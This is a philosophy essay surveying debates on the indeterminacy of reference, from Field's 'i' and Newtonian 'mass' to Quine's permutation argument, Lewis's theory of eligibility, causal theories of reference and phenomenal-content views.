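"'i' refers to i" is determinately true even though "i" is indeterminate, because the interpretations of "i" and "refers" vary together. Nothing in our use of "refers" links the foreign sign "/" to our "i", so "'/' refers to i" is neither true nor false. This explains why we can say that "i" refers to i but can't say the same of "/", without supposing that "i" is any more determinate. According to a note in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Field already had both ideas in 1974 but missed that combining them would preserve (R). He spelled this out in "Some Thoughts on Radical Indeterminacy" (1998).

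Davidson's defenders rely on the same device when they still say "'London' refers to London" after the swap. So a philosopher who accepts Field's treatment of "i" can't refute the global thesis by pointing out that "London" obviously refers to London. McGee says something similar about "rabbit". He thinks the meaning of "refer" makes it true that I refer to rabbits when I use the word "rabbit". He offers this as the solution to a paradox, since he also thinks reference is inscrutable.

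Field warns that his account doesn't refute Leeds by itself. It shows how indeterminacy in "i" would produce indeterminacy in "refers", but Leeds denies that we can make sense of indeterminacy in "i". Field therefore explains indeterminacy in "i" without mentioning reference, using his account of degrees of belief. On that account, we should have no confidence that / = i and none that \\ = i, but complete confidence that one of them is true. Even a philosopher who accepts Leeds's view of reference can accept that.

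This explains what it is to regard a sentence as indeterminate, which is not obviously the same as its being indeterminate. The Newtonians did not regard any sentence about mass as indeterminate. Field compares determinacy to objective chance, which he thinks we can explain only through its connection with our degrees of belief about things like coin tosses. He leaves open whether this makes chance or determinacy less real. But a follower of Leeds could fairly ask what it means to call a term in present physics indeterminate when no physicist yet treats it that way.

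Field's test also doesn't help a Quinean with "London". We have names for both supposed candidates and don't hesitate between them, because we are certain that London is not Sydney. A Quinean will say that this is to be expected, since "London is Sydney" is false on every permuted interpretation. But then the indeterminacy of "London" must consist in something other than the pattern of belief that Field uses to explain the indeterminacy of "i".

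### How far Field goes

Field accepts a great deal of indeterminacy in our own language, "far beyond mere vagueness", and thinks it may affect the number words. Arithmetic needs an endless series with a first member and a next member after each one, and many series of abstract objects have that structure. Field calls it "not implausible" that nothing settles which of these series "0", "1", "2" and so on stand for. If so, any abstract object might be a candidate for "i".

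One could reply that a numeral refers to a position in such a series, so that "2" refers to the third position, whichever objects occupy the series. Field points out that this doesn't settle what "i" refers to, because the two roots of −1 occupy structurally alike positions.

Field also thinks the concepts of set theory are indeterminate. There are more real numbers than whole numbers, but the usual axioms don't settle how many more. They allow the size of the set of real numbers to be the next infinite size up, or the 817th. He thinks we can adopt either answer without danger of error, because our concepts of set and membership are not determinate enough to rule out either one. Unlike the indeterminacy of "i", this indeterminacy leaves some sentences of our own language without a truth-value.

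Leeds objects that it is incoherent to accept set theory while regarding its concepts as indeterminate. Field replies that mathematicians who regard the concepts as indeterminate will work differently from those who don't. A mathematician who thinks the continuum has one correct size will look for evidence of what it is. One who thinks there is no fact about its size will regard each possibility as worth developing, and may use one theory in physics and an incompatible one elsewhere.

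Field takes his examples of indeterminacy from vague language, false or doubtful theories, and mathematics. None of this commits him to indeterminacy about rabbits or cities. He also defends the determinacy of at least one mathematical word, "finite". In a message to a mailing list, *Franzen on "which undecidables have determinate truth value"* (1998), he discusses his attempt to use empirical assumptions to explain how it could be determinate. He admits that this would not convince anyone who already thought "finite" was indeterminate. The explanation is meant for people who, like nearly everybody, are strongly inclined to think the word is determinate but can't see how it could be.

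This shows that Field treats each area of language separately and does not infer from indeterminacy in one area that there must be indeterminacy everywhere. It isn't quite a rejection of the global thesis, because Field is asking there whether sentences containing "finite" have determinate truth-values, and a permutation would leave those truth-values unchanged.

### The background to the tie over "mass"

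The argument for the global thesis depends on premise 5, that every term has candidates and the facts don't determine which of them is correct. The "mass" case shows only that this is true of some terms. We also need to ask how we discovered the indeterminacy in "mass".

Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, begins with a detective who says that Jack the Ripper did various things. The detective's other words already have referents, and they make "Jack the Ripper" refer to whoever did those things or comes closest to having done them. If two people come equally close and nobody comes closer, the name refers equally to both. Lewis cites Field's "mass" as an example and calls this "moderate indeterminacy", because the rival interpretations have much in common. He thinks we can't deny that it exists.

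Newtonians were in the detective's position when they used "mass", because they already had words for bodies, distances, times and motions. Given roughly what those words referred to, the facts ruled out volume, temperature and electric charge as referents for "mass", leaving only rest mass, relativistic mass and perhaps a few other quantities. If "velocity" could have referred to anything at all, we would have had no reason to focus on rest mass and relativistic mass.

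So premise 3, as Field supports it, depends on considerable determinacy elsewhere. We found the tie over "mass" by relying on facts that exclude nearly every other candidate, so it is hardly evidence that such ties exist everywhere.

A Quinean can answer that we held the other words fixed only for convenience, and that their reference needs explaining too. Lewis agrees that the detective's method can give new words reference only if other words already refer. He calls the view that the method applies to our entire vocabulary at once, so that our words refer to whatever would make our total theory true, "global descriptivism". This view leads to radical indeterminacy, because almost any world contains enough things for almost any theory to have countless interpretations that make it true. It also leads to Putnam's conclusion that an ideal theory could not be false, which Lewis finds incredible.

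So the Quinean has to add the premise that the permutation argument also needed:

5a. Nothing fixes what our vocabulary as a whole refers to except the requirement that whole sentences have the right truth-values or truth-conditions.

Together, 5a and the permutation argument establish premise 5. But they would give us the global thesis even if Newton had been right about mass, so the indeterminacy of "mass" is now unnecessary to the argument. Williams treats global descriptivism as the simplest way to develop the idea behind 5a, and Davidson's and Lewis's theories of interpretation as more sophisticated ways. But Nimtz (2005) argues that a philosopher can share Quine's and Davidson's general approach to meaning and still avoid the indeterminacy of reference.

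### Whether every constraint is just more theory

Putnam has an argument for something like 5a. Suppose we say that causal connections help to fix what words refer to. This adds a sentence about causation to our total theory, but some interpretations make the enlarged theory true while giving "London" and "causes" strange referents. Putnam concludes that the causal account is just more theory and doesn't rule out any of these interpretations.

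Lewis replies that this confuses a constraint with a statement of that constraint. If causal connections fix reference, an acceptable interpretation has to match words with the things actually causally connected to them. Making the sentence "causal connections fix reference" true by reinterpreting "causal" isn't enough.

The Quinean can then ask what fixes the reference of the words in Lewis's reply. Any answer raises the same question, so Lewis can't win the debate by answering. But he points out that his account might still be correct, and stated in words whose reference is determinate because of the very constraint they describe. I think he is right, though this doesn't give us an independent reason to believe in any particular constraint.

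Lewis thinks Putnam's argument is better motivated by the idea that language is a human convention. If we decide how our words refer, any constraint on reference must come from something we say or think, and what we say or think is part of the total theory. Lewis concludes that reference can't be entirely up to us. In *Truth and the Absence of Fact*, Fumerton suggests a related reason to doubt that all representation is conventional: we can assign words to things only if we already have some other way of representing those things.

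The phrase "the same kinds of fact" in premise 5 needs care if something other than the truth of sentences can constrain reference. Causal connections are one possible constraint. Lewis prefers another, eligibility, on which some things are better suited to be referents because they mark real similarities in nature. The table shows how four pairs of candidate referents fare.

| Candidates | Truth-conditions of sentences | Causal connections | Eligibility |
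|---|---|---|---|
| Rest mass and relativistic mass, for "mass" | Tie, though a few principles change truth-value | Tie: a lump of lead on a balance has both | Close: both are physical quantities |
| The two roots of −1, for "i" | Tie | Tie: we have no causal contact with either | Tie: they are structurally identical |
| London and Sydney, for "London" | Tie | Favours London | Favours London: after the swap, "is in Europe" is true of a miscellaneous class |
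| Rabbits and rabbit stages, for "rabbit" | Tie, if Williams is right | Close to a tie: whenever a rabbit causes a remark, so does a stage | Disputed |

The ties over "mass" and "i" don't depend on 5a. Someone who believes in causal connections and eligibility can accept both ties and still deny that "London" might refer to Sydney. The swap of cities affects every referring term, but the tie holds only if we consider nothing except whole sentences. Quine's rabbit example is harder to deal with, but it covers only things that last through time, so it doesn't establish premise 5 either.

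## The case that local and global indeterminacy differ in kind

If causal connections and eligibility help to fix reference, they break the tie between London and Sydney but not the tie over "mass". A defender of determinacy can go further and argue that the two cases differ in kind, so that local indeterminacy would be no evidence for global indeterminacy even if both were real.

### Rival theories of meaning

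A theory of meaning for English assigns a referent to every word and uses these referents to work out when each sentence is true. If Quine is right, many such theories fit the facts equally well, including one that assigns rabbits to "rabbit" and another that assigns stages of rabbits. Eklund places Quine's indeterminacy in the choice between these theories, each of which can treat "rabbit" as perfectly determinate.

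He thinks every acceptable theory has to include the indeterminacy of "mass" or "bald". Newton's word "mass" is indeterminate in a way that "rest mass" is not, and a theory that assigned rest mass to both would miss the difference. The difference would remain even if Quine were right, because "rest mass" would then be indeterminate only in Quine's way, while Newton's word would be indeterminate in both ways.

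It is less clear that the indeterminacy of "mass" has to be treated inside each theory. Williams invents a word, "Lonis", and supposes that London and Paris are equally good candidates for its referent, given everything that fixes meaning. We can build one theory that includes both assignments and apply the supervaluationist's rule. Or we can keep two ordinary theories, one assigning London to "Lonis" and the other assigning Paris, and count something as a fact about meaning only if both theories imply it.

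| | One combined theory | Two theories side by side |
|---|---|---|
| "Lonis is in Europe" | True | It is a fact that the sentence is true |
| "Lonis is in England" | Neither true nor false | The sentence is true or false, but there is no fact as to which |
| The referent of "Lonis" | "Lonis" partially refers to each city | "Lonis" refers to London or to Paris, but there is no fact as to which |

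Williams marginally prefers the second method for indeterminate reference. We could also use it for "mass", with one theory assigning rest mass and another assigning relativistic mass. Neither theory would then mark the word as special, and Eklund's contrast would seem to depend on which method we choose.

Eklund could answer that each of these theories, taken alone, would be wrong about some sentences. For the 2 kg body moving at 0.6c, one theory makes "its mass exceeds 2.2 kg" false and the other makes it true, but on Field's view the sentence is neither. The rival theories in the permutation argument do not have this problem. A theory that assigns Sydney to "London" and adjusts the predicates gives every sentence the right truth-conditions, so we could adopt it and ignore the others.

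This criterion works for the inscrutability of reference but less well for Quine's stronger thesis about translation. As *Vagueness and Second-Level Indeterminacy* points out, Quine thought that some sentences are true on one acceptable assignment and false on another, yet he required each assignment to make every sentence either true or false. Rival theories of that kind disagree about sentences, as the two theories of "mass" do. Without his requirement, each theory would leave the disputed sentences neither true nor false.

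Indeterminacy between theories can also be harmless. Theorists of meaning often say that "is the father of" stands for a set of ordered pairs, each consisting of a father and his child. To build an ordered pair out of ordinary sets, which have no order, they usually define ⟨a, b⟩ as {{a}, {a, b}}, but {{b}, {a, b}} would work equally well. Williams finds it incredible that English would favour one of these definitions. He says it would be worrying if there were a fact about it, and calls the indeterminacy innocuous. He thinks the indeterminacy of "mass" is illuminating because it helps explain how we can still talk about reference when scientific theories change. The swap of London and Sydney isn't illuminating in this way, and few people would call it innocuous.

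So Eklund's distinction doesn't coincide with the one between local and global indeterminacy. The indeterminacy of "i" between the two roots of −1 is local, but either choice gives every sentence of ordinary mathematics the right truth value, as in the permutation argument. If Eklund's distinction is sound, it shows that "mass" differs from the swapped cities, but not that every local case resembles "mass".

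### Sources and attitudes

Eklund also distinguishes the cases by what causes the indeterminacy, which is a false theory for "mass" and an incomplete definition for "nice1". If Quine is right, "rabbit" has neither defect and is indeterminate because even all the facts relevant to its reference don't settle it.

A Quinean can reply that the source is the same at a more general level, since in every case the facts that fix reference do not determine a single candidate. Eklund allows for this possibility, saying that the kinds seem distinct at first sight but that some may turn out to be the same.

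In his later paper, Eklund suggests making the question more precise by asking whether two cases of indeterminacy require the same logic, and whether they call for the same attitude from someone who recognises them. It might be reasonable to reject "14 is nice1", since nobody has decided that 14 counts. Someone who rejects it may still be more ambivalent about "this object has a mass of 2.5 kg", if that sentence is true of one candidate and false of the other. A supervaluationist will probably not see this difference, because both sentences are true on some acceptable interpretations and false on others.

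The test gives a clearer result for the swapped cities. Accepting the global thesis should change what we believe about the word "London", but not what we believe about the city. "London is in Europe" is true on both the ordinary and the swapped interpretation, so a person who accepts the thesis should believe the sentence as firmly as before.

### Why nobody would be definitely bald

A Quinean might still want to treat all indeterminacy alike by putting the sharpenings of vague words and the permuted interpretations on a single list of acceptable interpretations. "Definitely" would then mean "on every interpretation on the list". Williams shows this has a strange consequence.

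Suppose Yul has no hair and Lenny has a full head of hair. Suppose also that we swap the two men in the ordinary interpretation of English.

| | Ordinary interpretation | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| "Yul" refers to | Yul | Lenny |
| "Bald" is true of Yul | Yes | No |
| "Bald" is true of Lenny | No | Yes |
| "Yul is bald" | True | True |

Someone is definitely bald only if "bald" is true of the same person on every interpretation. "Bald" isn't true of Yul after the swap or of Lenny before it, so neither is definitely bald. We can swap any other hairless man with somebody who has hair, so "someone is definitely bald" is false. The argument works for any predicate that is true of some things and not others. For example, nothing would be definitely a rabbit.

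"Definitely, Yul is bald" is still true, because the whole sentence "Yul is bald" is true on both interpretations. "Definitely, someone is bald" is also true. But because "Yul" now refers to different people on different interpretations, we can no longer infer from "Definitely, Yul is bald" that there is someone who is definitely bald. That inference is valid when we consider only the sharpenings of "bald", since "Yul" refers to the same man on all of them, and "definitely, Yul is bald" is then equivalent to "Yul is definitely bald".

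Williams uses the same fact to state the global thesis without using any word for reference. If the thesis is true, nothing is definitely not London. Although this sounds like a remark about geography, it is compatible with "Definitely, Sydney is not London", which is true on every interpretation.

The loss of "someone is definitely bald" matters because supervaluationists use such sentences to explain the sorites paradox. They hold that there is a number of hairs at which baldness ends, and they must explain why this seems incredible. One explanation is that we hear it as the claim that a sharp line separates the definitely bald from the definitely not bald, which is false because the borderline cases come between them.

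If the list includes permuted interpretations, the claim is still false, but only because nobody is definitely bald or definitely not bald. The same claim about "has fewer than 10,000 hairs" would be false for the same reason. Yet nobody finds it incredible that this phrase has an exact cut-off, so the explanation no longer distinguishes vague expressions from precise ones.

### Two kinds of "definitely"

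The Quinean can restore part of the explanation by using whole sentences. One series of sentences runs from "a man with no hairs is bald" and "a man with one hair is bald" up to "a man with 100,000 hairs is bald". Permuted interpretations don't affect which of these sentences are definitely true or definitely false, because each permutation preserves their truth-values. No definitely true sentence in this series comes immediately before a definitely false one. In the corresponding series for "has fewer than 10,000 hairs", the definitely true sentence about 9,999 hairs comes immediately before the definitely false sentence about 10,000. So the Quinean can still explain what is special about "bald", but has to deny that anyone is definitely bald.

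It seems better to have two operators. Suppose "bald" has the three sharpenings we used earlier, with limits of 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 hairs. Each has an ordinary version and a version with Yul and Lenny swapped, which gives one group of three ordinary interpretations and one group of three swapped ones. Let the ordinary "definitely" range over only the interpretations in one group. In the first group "bald" is true of Yul on all three interpretations, and in the second it is true of Lenny on all three (assuming he has more than 20,000 hairs). So "someone is definitely bald" is true whichever group we start from. A second operator, which ranges over both groups, can express the indeterminacy of reference.

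This arrangement is close to Eklund's, which places vagueness inside each theory of meaning and Quine's indeterminacy between theories. Williams defines an operator that ranges over rival theories, and notes that his method of keeping the theories side by side cleanly separates indeterminate reference from vagueness.

The Quinean has a good reason to separate local from global indeterminacy. The permutation proof also covers sentences that contain the ordinary "definitely", provided we permute all of its sharpenings together. A permuted theory therefore keeps "someone is definitely bald" true, along with every other true sentence. The sentence became false only when we combined the theories into one list. So the argument doesn't refute the global thesis, but it shows that anyone who accepts it should not treat global indeterminacy as more of the indeterminacy we find in "bald".

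Williams's argument assumes that vagueness consists in a word's having several acceptable interpretations, and that "definitely" helps to explain the sorites paradox. He defends neither assumption, and he regards the first as controversial. An epistemicist would reject it.

Local indeterminacy can also make trouble for "someone is definitely bald". In the Problem of the Many, many collections of atoms are equally good candidates for being Yul. If exactly one of them is a man on each sharpening, but not the same one on every sharpening, then nothing is definitely a bald man. Lewis suggested that all the candidates are men, but that they overlap so much that we ordinarily count them as one. Williams thinks this solves the problem. No similar solution would help with the swap, because Lenny is not a hairless man who almost completely overlaps Yul.

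### The costs of global indeterminacy

Williams objects that, if the global thesis is true, nothing settles whether "London" keeps the same referent from one premise of an argument to the next. If every kind of indeterminacy had this consequence, the objection would apply to the local cases too.

If it is indeterminate whether a name refers to a thing at one time, and indeterminate whether it refers to that thing later, it doesn't directly follow that it is indeterminate whether the name refers to the thing at both times. Williams gives a counterexample to an inference of the same form. On the global thesis, it is indeterminate whether "Billy" refers to the Taj Mahal and indeterminate whether it refers to the Eiffel Tower, but it is determinate that it doesn't refer to both.

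The instability comes from the further premise that only whole sentences constrain interpretation, because nothing then rules out a mixture of two permuted interpretations.

The rule that lets us infer any sentence from itself shows why this would be harmful. If we say "it is now five o'clock" at five and repeat it an hour later, we have followed the rule but gone from a truth to a falsehood. David Kaplan's account of validity avoids this result by requiring only that the conclusion be true in any single context in which the premises are true. But reasoning takes time, so people never reason within a single context. Williams concludes that a particular piece of reasoning is logically good only if its form is valid and its words keep their referents throughout. On the global thesis, no reasoning would determinately meet the second condition.

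The second condition is easier to meet if we accept only local indeterminacy. If we reject the global thesis, we must think something besides whole sentences constrains interpretation, and this may also prevent "mass" from referring to rest mass in one premise and relativistic mass in the next. On Lewis's view, for instance, we could compare the ways a word's referent might depend on the occasion. Williams suggests that a constant referent is more eligible than one that changes arbitrarily. It would then be better to interpret "mass" as always referring to rest mass, or always to relativistic mass, than as switching between them. He doesn't think every theory will give this result, and says we have to examine them one at a time.

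Williams also considers a problem that the global thesis raises for our understanding of language. Many philosophers think that understanding a word involves beliefs about what it refers to. If the global thesis is true, there is no fact about whether "London" refers to London, at least in the sense of "refers" that philosophers are trying to explain. To understand the word, somebody who accepted the thesis would need to believe that "London" refers to London while thinking that no fact makes this true, which would be like saying "it's raining, and there is no fact about whether it's raining".

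Someone who accepts that a term's reference is locally indeterminate can usually still hold a weaker belief about what it refers to. Exactly which rocks belong to Kilimanjaro may be unsettled, but we can believe that "Kilimanjaro" refers to a mountain-like body of rock larger than any other in Africa, since every candidate fits that description. Similarly, a Newtonian could correctly believe that "mass" referred to a quantity that can be measured with a balance. On the global thesis, no description would work, because it would have to fit every object.

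Williams doesn't consider this decisive. It is controversial whether understanding requires beliefs about individual words rather than whole sentences. And perhaps the content of the belief varies with the reference of the word, much as "refers" varied with "i" in Field's account. The belief could then be determinately true even though the word's reference is indeterminate.

McGee found another problem, which concerns things that might not have existed. Suppose the swap makes "Billy" refer to the Taj Mahal, and consider a possible situation in which Billy exists but the Taj Mahal was never built. If we keep the same swap, "Billy" refers to something that doesn't exist in that situation. If we choose a different swap for each situation, so that the name always refers to something that exists there, "Billy" stands for different things in different situations. But most philosophers think that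 a proper name stands for the thing it actually names, even when we use it to describe other possible situations.

Williams thinks a believer in the global thesis can accept either result. We refer to Beethoven, who no longer exists, and the evidence that names keep their referents comes from the truth conditions of whole sentences, which the swap preserves. But he can't see how to make a parallel objection to local indeterminacy.

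### Eligibility

Lewis's theory of eligibility is the main attempt to accept local indeterminacy while blocking the global kind. On this theory, an interpretation is better, other things being equal, if it assigns more natural referents. The standard example uses Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue". On one version, a thing is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Grue things need not resemble one another in colour as green things do, so green is the more eligible referent.

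For Lewis, the most natural properties are the fundamental ones, which he expected physics to discover, and other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of the fundamental ones. By this standard, an interpretation that swaps London and Sydney is worse than the ordinary one. Sydney is as good a referent as London, but the swapped interpretation makes "is in Europe" much more complicated. The predicate is then true of a thing if the thing is in Europe and is neither London nor Sydney, or if it is Sydney and London is in Europe, or if it is London and Sydney is in Europe. Every other predicate needs similar clauses, and permutations that move more things need more clauses.

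Williams thinks eligibility follows from Lewis's general account of simplicity and so is not just a rule invented to avoid an unwelcome conclusion. When two scientific theories fit the data equally well, we prefer the simpler one, and Lewis holds that we should compare their simplicity by writing both in terms of natural properties. If we choose between theories of meaning in the same way, we will prefer the one that assigns natural referents, because we can state it more briefly.

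The theory allows local indeterminacy because some candidates are about equally natural. Examples are rest mass and relativistic mass, and the possible boundaries for "bald", which differ only in a number.

But Lewis's theory might remove local indeterminacy too. Relativistic mass depends on a body's speed in a chosen frame and rest mass does not, so rest mass is arguably more natural. If any advantage in naturalness were enough, "mass" would have referred to rest mass all along, as Earman and Fine claimed. Even "bald" might get an exact boundary, if one number of hairs happened to be slightly easier to define than the others. To preserve local indeterminacy, Lewis has to say that small advantages in naturalness don't settle reference, or that a less natural candidate can make up for being less natural by fitting more of what speakers say, as relativistic mass may do.

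Either answer is reasonable, but Williams points out that we still need to explain how to weigh eligibility against fit, and what makes large-scale things such as cities natural. Until then, we can use the theory to explain why "London" doesn't refer to Sydney, but not to determine exactly where local indeterminacy begins. It is also unclear whether rabbits are more eligible than rabbit stages.

### Reference to the wrong things

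Williams raises the more serious objection that eligibility can favour a crazy interpretation. He aims it mainly at global descriptivism, on which the right interpretation is the one that makes our total theory true.

We saw that Henkin's method can make a theory about dogs true by letting "dog" stand for certain numbers. If a first-order theory is consistent and a mechanical rule can list its axioms, we can also define in arithmetical terms which numbers each predicate is true of. The definitions may be long, but their length depends on the theory and not on the physics of dogs.

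A definition of "dog" in terms of fundamental physical properties has to describe how particles can be arranged to make a dog. The more complicated the physical world is, the longer this definition will be. So if the world is complicated enough and our language is simple enough, the arithmetical interpretation will have the shorter definitions. It also makes the total theory true, so it is the better interpretation. "Dog" would then determinately refer to certain numbers.

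Here eligibility selects a single interpretation, as it should, but it selects the wrong one. This differs from the problem Lewis set out to solve, which was that "dog" would have too many referents if the permutation argument succeeded.

Williams thinks Lewis can avoid this only by accepting "emergent" fundamental properties, which are fundamental properties of large and complicated things. The definition of "dog" could then be short however complicated the particles are. But this conflicts with Lewis's hope that physics would supply all the fundamental properties.

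One might instead require an interpretation to give sentences the right truth-conditions, not merely to make the total theory true. Numbers have their arithmetical properties necessarily, so if "dog" meant some arithmetical property, "there are dogs" could not have been false. To get the truth-conditions right, we would have to let "dog" stand for different numbers in different possible situations, depending on whether those situations contained dogs. Specifying the situations in physical terms would presumably make the definition long again. This reply seems promising for interpretationists who start from truth-conditions, although it doesn't help global descriptivism. The objection also assumes that arithmetical definitions count as natural if they are short, which Lewis might dispute.

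### Causal constraints

A causal theory of reference blocks the swap without relying on naturalness. Fodor held that reference must be a relation we can describe without words like "refers" or "means", because he thought physicists would never list aboutness among the ultimate properties of things. "If aboutness is real, it must be really something else", he wrote, and he tried to identify it with a causal relation between things and words. If he is right, "London" refers to London because London stands in that relation to the word, and the truth-conditions of sentences follow from what their words refer to. Interpretationists explain reference and truth-conditions in the opposite order.

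Williams agrees that the permutation argument then fails, though it is still hard to explain on a causal theory why "rabbit" refers to rabbits rather than rabbit stages. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny call this sort of difficulty the qua problem. "Mass" also remains indeterminate, as we saw with the lump of lead. So a causal theory, like Lewis's theory, allows some local indeterminacy but rules out the most extreme form of global indeterminacy.

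A causal theory has more trouble with words for things that don't cause anything. Numbers have no effects on us, so it doesn't exclude a permutation that exchanges 2 and 3 and leaves cities alone. Williams says a good theory of meaning should apply to all words, including prepositions and words like "very", and he counts it in interpretationism's favor that it does. A causal theorist could add eligibility for mathematical words, since the swapped interpretation of "plus" is more complicated than the ordinary one. Otherwise there would be a good deal of indeterminacy in mathematics, as Field is willing to allow, but it would not follow that "London" is indeterminate.

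Putnam replies that a causal constraint is "just more theory". If he is right, even this limit disappears. Lewis answers that Putnam confuses a constraint with a statement of it. Williams agrees with Lewis and thinks attempts to extend the permutation argument to causal theories have failed.

Putnam's reply would also undermine the permutation argument if applied consistently. That argument assumes that an acceptable interpretation must give whole sentences the right truth-values or truth-conditions. This is also a constraint, and we could add "most of what people say is true" to our theory. An interpretation could make that sentence true by reinterpreting "true", and still make most of what people say false. If a constraint on reference could only be a sentence like this, a permutation would not have to preserve the truth of "London is in Europe". Putnam therefore has to apply the constraint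 on whole sentences to the interpretations themselves, and he needs a reason not to treat the causal constraint the same way.

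## The view that conscious experience fixes content

A causal theory of reference can explain why "London" doesn't refer to Sydney, but it has trouble explaining why "rabbit" refers to rabbits rather than rabbit stages. Some philosophers conclude that our relations to our surroundings could never determine what we are thinking about, and that conscious experience must do so. There is something it is like to taste coffee or see red, which philosophers call the phenomenology of the experience.

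Horgan and Tienson (2002) hold that phenomenology alone determines a kind of content that is pervasive in human mental life. Their main example is the experience of seeing a crooked picture. The experience is accurate only if there is a crooked picture in front of you. Anyone with the same experiences could check its accuracy in the same ways, for instance by seeming to hold a level against the frame. So they think the experience itself determines what would make it accurate, whatever your surroundings are really like. They say the same about conscious thoughts, such as the belief that a picture behind you is crooked.

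### The determinacy argument

Graham, Horgan and Tienson also argue for this view from the determinacy of thought. Pautz reconstructs their argument roughly as follows:

1. There generally are determinate facts about what we believe and mean.
2. The physical facts don't determine what we believe and mean.
3. If the physical facts don't, only the phenomenology of thinking could.
4. So the phenomenology of thinking determines what we believe and mean.

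The physical facts here include our behaviour, our causal links to our surroundings and what happens in our brains. Premise 2 relies on Quine's rabbit argument and on the problem that Kripke found in Wittgenstein and illustrated with arithmetic. Suppose "quus" is a function that gives the same results as "plus" except for numbers too large for any of us to compute. Everything we do with the word "plus", or are disposed to do, fits both functions. It is then hard to say what makes our belief the belief that two plus two is four and not the belief that two quus two is four.

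Premise 3 requires thinking to have a phenomenology beyond that of the senses. Horgan and Tienson ask us to imagine hearing the sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring", first as a remark about relatives who come to visit and then as a remark about going to see them. The sound and any mental images may be the same both times, but they think the whole experience is different. Philosophers call the supposed extra element cognitive phenomenology. According to Horgan and Tienson, it changes whenever the content of a thought changes.

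Graham, Horgan and Tienson apply this view to Quine's example. They say that what it is like to think "Lo, a rabbit" is different from what it is like to think "Lo, a collection of undetached rabbit parts", and that this difference settles what the physical facts leave open. They accept that their view might amount to dualism. They say much less about how phenomenology fixes content. Galen Strawson, who holds a similar view, answers that question with "It just can". In a passage that Pautz quotes, Horgan and Graham call a detailed account "an agenda item for the future".

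Even if the two rabbit thoughts feel different, it follows only that they are different thoughts. A Quinean can accept this, because a permutation keeps different extensions different. Similarly, the signs "i" and "−i" stand for different numbers, though nothing settles which number each one stands for. An answer to Quine has to show that the feeling makes one of the thoughts about rabbits.

Defenders of this view think conscious experience fixes content because they hold that cognitive experiences have content built into them. Pautz contrasts this with Kripke, who considered the suggestion that meaning something is a special experience but treated such experiences as "raw feels" with no content of their own. If the defenders are right, they have an answer to Quine, but we can't establish that they are right just by noticing that two thoughts feel different.

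### What the Newtonians would have said

A few indeterminate terms don't refute premise 1, which says only that content is generally determinate, but they do weaken our reasons for believing it. Horgan and Graham say that determinacy "is just obvious". White also starts from how things seem to the thinker. When he thinks about rabbits, it seems clear to him that he isn't thinking about rabbit stages or undetached rabbit parts. But a physicist in 1800 would presumably have been just as sure that he had one particular quantity in mind when he thought about mass, so this kind of clarity is a fallible sign of determinacy.

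A defender could reply that the Newtonians had never heard of rest mass or relativistic mass, so they couldn't ask themselves which of the two they meant. But we can think about rabbit parts, and when we do, we find that they are not what we meant by "rabbit", which is better evidence than a mere absence of doubt.

It is still not evidence against Quine, because he can agree that "I am thinking about rabbits and not about rabbit parts" is true. The sentence stays true if "thinking about" varies along with "rabbit", as "refers" did with "i". The reply also doesn't help with the terms of current physics, if Field is right that some of them may be indeterminate in ways nobody has noticed.

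We trust our memories although they sometimes deceive us, and perhaps we should trust our sense of determinacy in the same way, but it seems harder to check. We can check a memory against a diary or another person's account, and physicists had an independent check on "mass" once they had a theory that contained two quantities. It is hard to see what an independent check on "rabbit" would be. If Quine is right, no discovery about rabbits could confirm our sense of determinacy or show that it is mistaken.

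### Narrow content

Defenders of the determinacy argument can also say that it is not about reference. Suppose the lakes on a distant planet contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Someone there could have exactly the same experiences as you, yet think about that liquid when you think about water. Philosophers call the content you share with this person narrow, and the content that depends on your surroundings wide. The narrow content of "water is wet" might be that the watery stuff around here is wet.

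*Intentionality and Phenomenology* (2003) notes that Loar, like Horgan and Tienson, argues that phenomenology determines only narrow content. Horgan and Tienson think wide truth-conditions depend partly on which things in the thinker's surroundings satisfy the thinker's phenomenology.

This may explain what went wrong with "mass". Perhaps the Newtonians' thoughts had a determinate narrow content, because they conceived of a single quantity that satisfied both the momentum principle and the invariance principle. Nothing in the world satisfied both, but two quantities came close. Their thoughts would then be indeterminate only in their relation to the world. When the Newtonians felt sure they had one quantity in mind, they were right about how they conceived of mass. "Rabbit" does not have this problem, because whole animals fit the way we conceive of rabbits.

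The reply explains how the two cases could differ, but it weakens premise 1. That premise seemed obvious in large part because we are convinced that we are thinking about rabbits and not about their parts, which is a conviction about what our thoughts refer to. If the Newtonians' similar conviction was reliable only about narrow content, ours may be too.

Pautz lists contents about rabbits and water among those that phenomenology could not determine if it is intrinsic to the thinker. A person surrounded by a different species that looked just like rabbits could share all our experiences. So experience could at most make "Lo, a rabbit" a thought about a whole, lasting animal of a certain appearance, and our surroundings would have to make it a thought about rabbits in particular.

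A defender can accept this and still exclude rabbit parts, since they are not whole animals. But determinate reference then requires both a determinate way of conceiving of something and a world that contains just one thing, or one kind of thing, that fits. Introspection could tell us only about the first. The second requirement was not met for "mass", and nobody noticed for two centuries. We therefore need to know which kind of content premise 1 is about, and one objection to Horgan and Tienson in *Phenomenology and Perceptual Content* (2019) is that they don't make this clear.

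It is also doubtful that narrow content is always determinate. If Papineau is right about imprecise definitions, the Newtonians may never have decided whether mass had to satisfy both principles or only most of what they believed about it. Their conscious experience of thinking about mass seems unlikely to have settled this.

"Bald" is a clearer problem, because its indeterminacy doesn't come from the surroundings. Someone who had hallucinated every head they saw would be just as unable to classify Harry as we are. McGinn says that a vague word such as "bald" may determinately express an indeterminate meaning. A defender could likewise say that experience determinately gives us one vague concept.

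But our vague concepts have many close alternatives, which are also vague and have slightly different borderline cases, as Eklund argued about "cloud". Thinking "Harry is bald" with our concept is unlikely to feel different from thinking it with the nearest alternative. If it feels the same, experience doesn't settle which of the two concepts we have. Defenders of the view can probably accept this much indeterminacy, because experience doesn't need to be that precise to distinguish a rabbit from its foot.

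### Whether introspection could establish determinacy

Pautz thinks premise 1 may be true of some beliefs and not of others. A belief that comes directly from perception, such as the belief that there is something round in front of you, might have determinate content because it is closely connected with sensory experience, while beliefs about electrons or arithmetic might be radically indeterminate. Horgan and Graham would say that this conflicts with what is obvious. Pautz asks how introspection could make us certain about such a theoretical question, especially when Quine and many others have reached the opposite answer.

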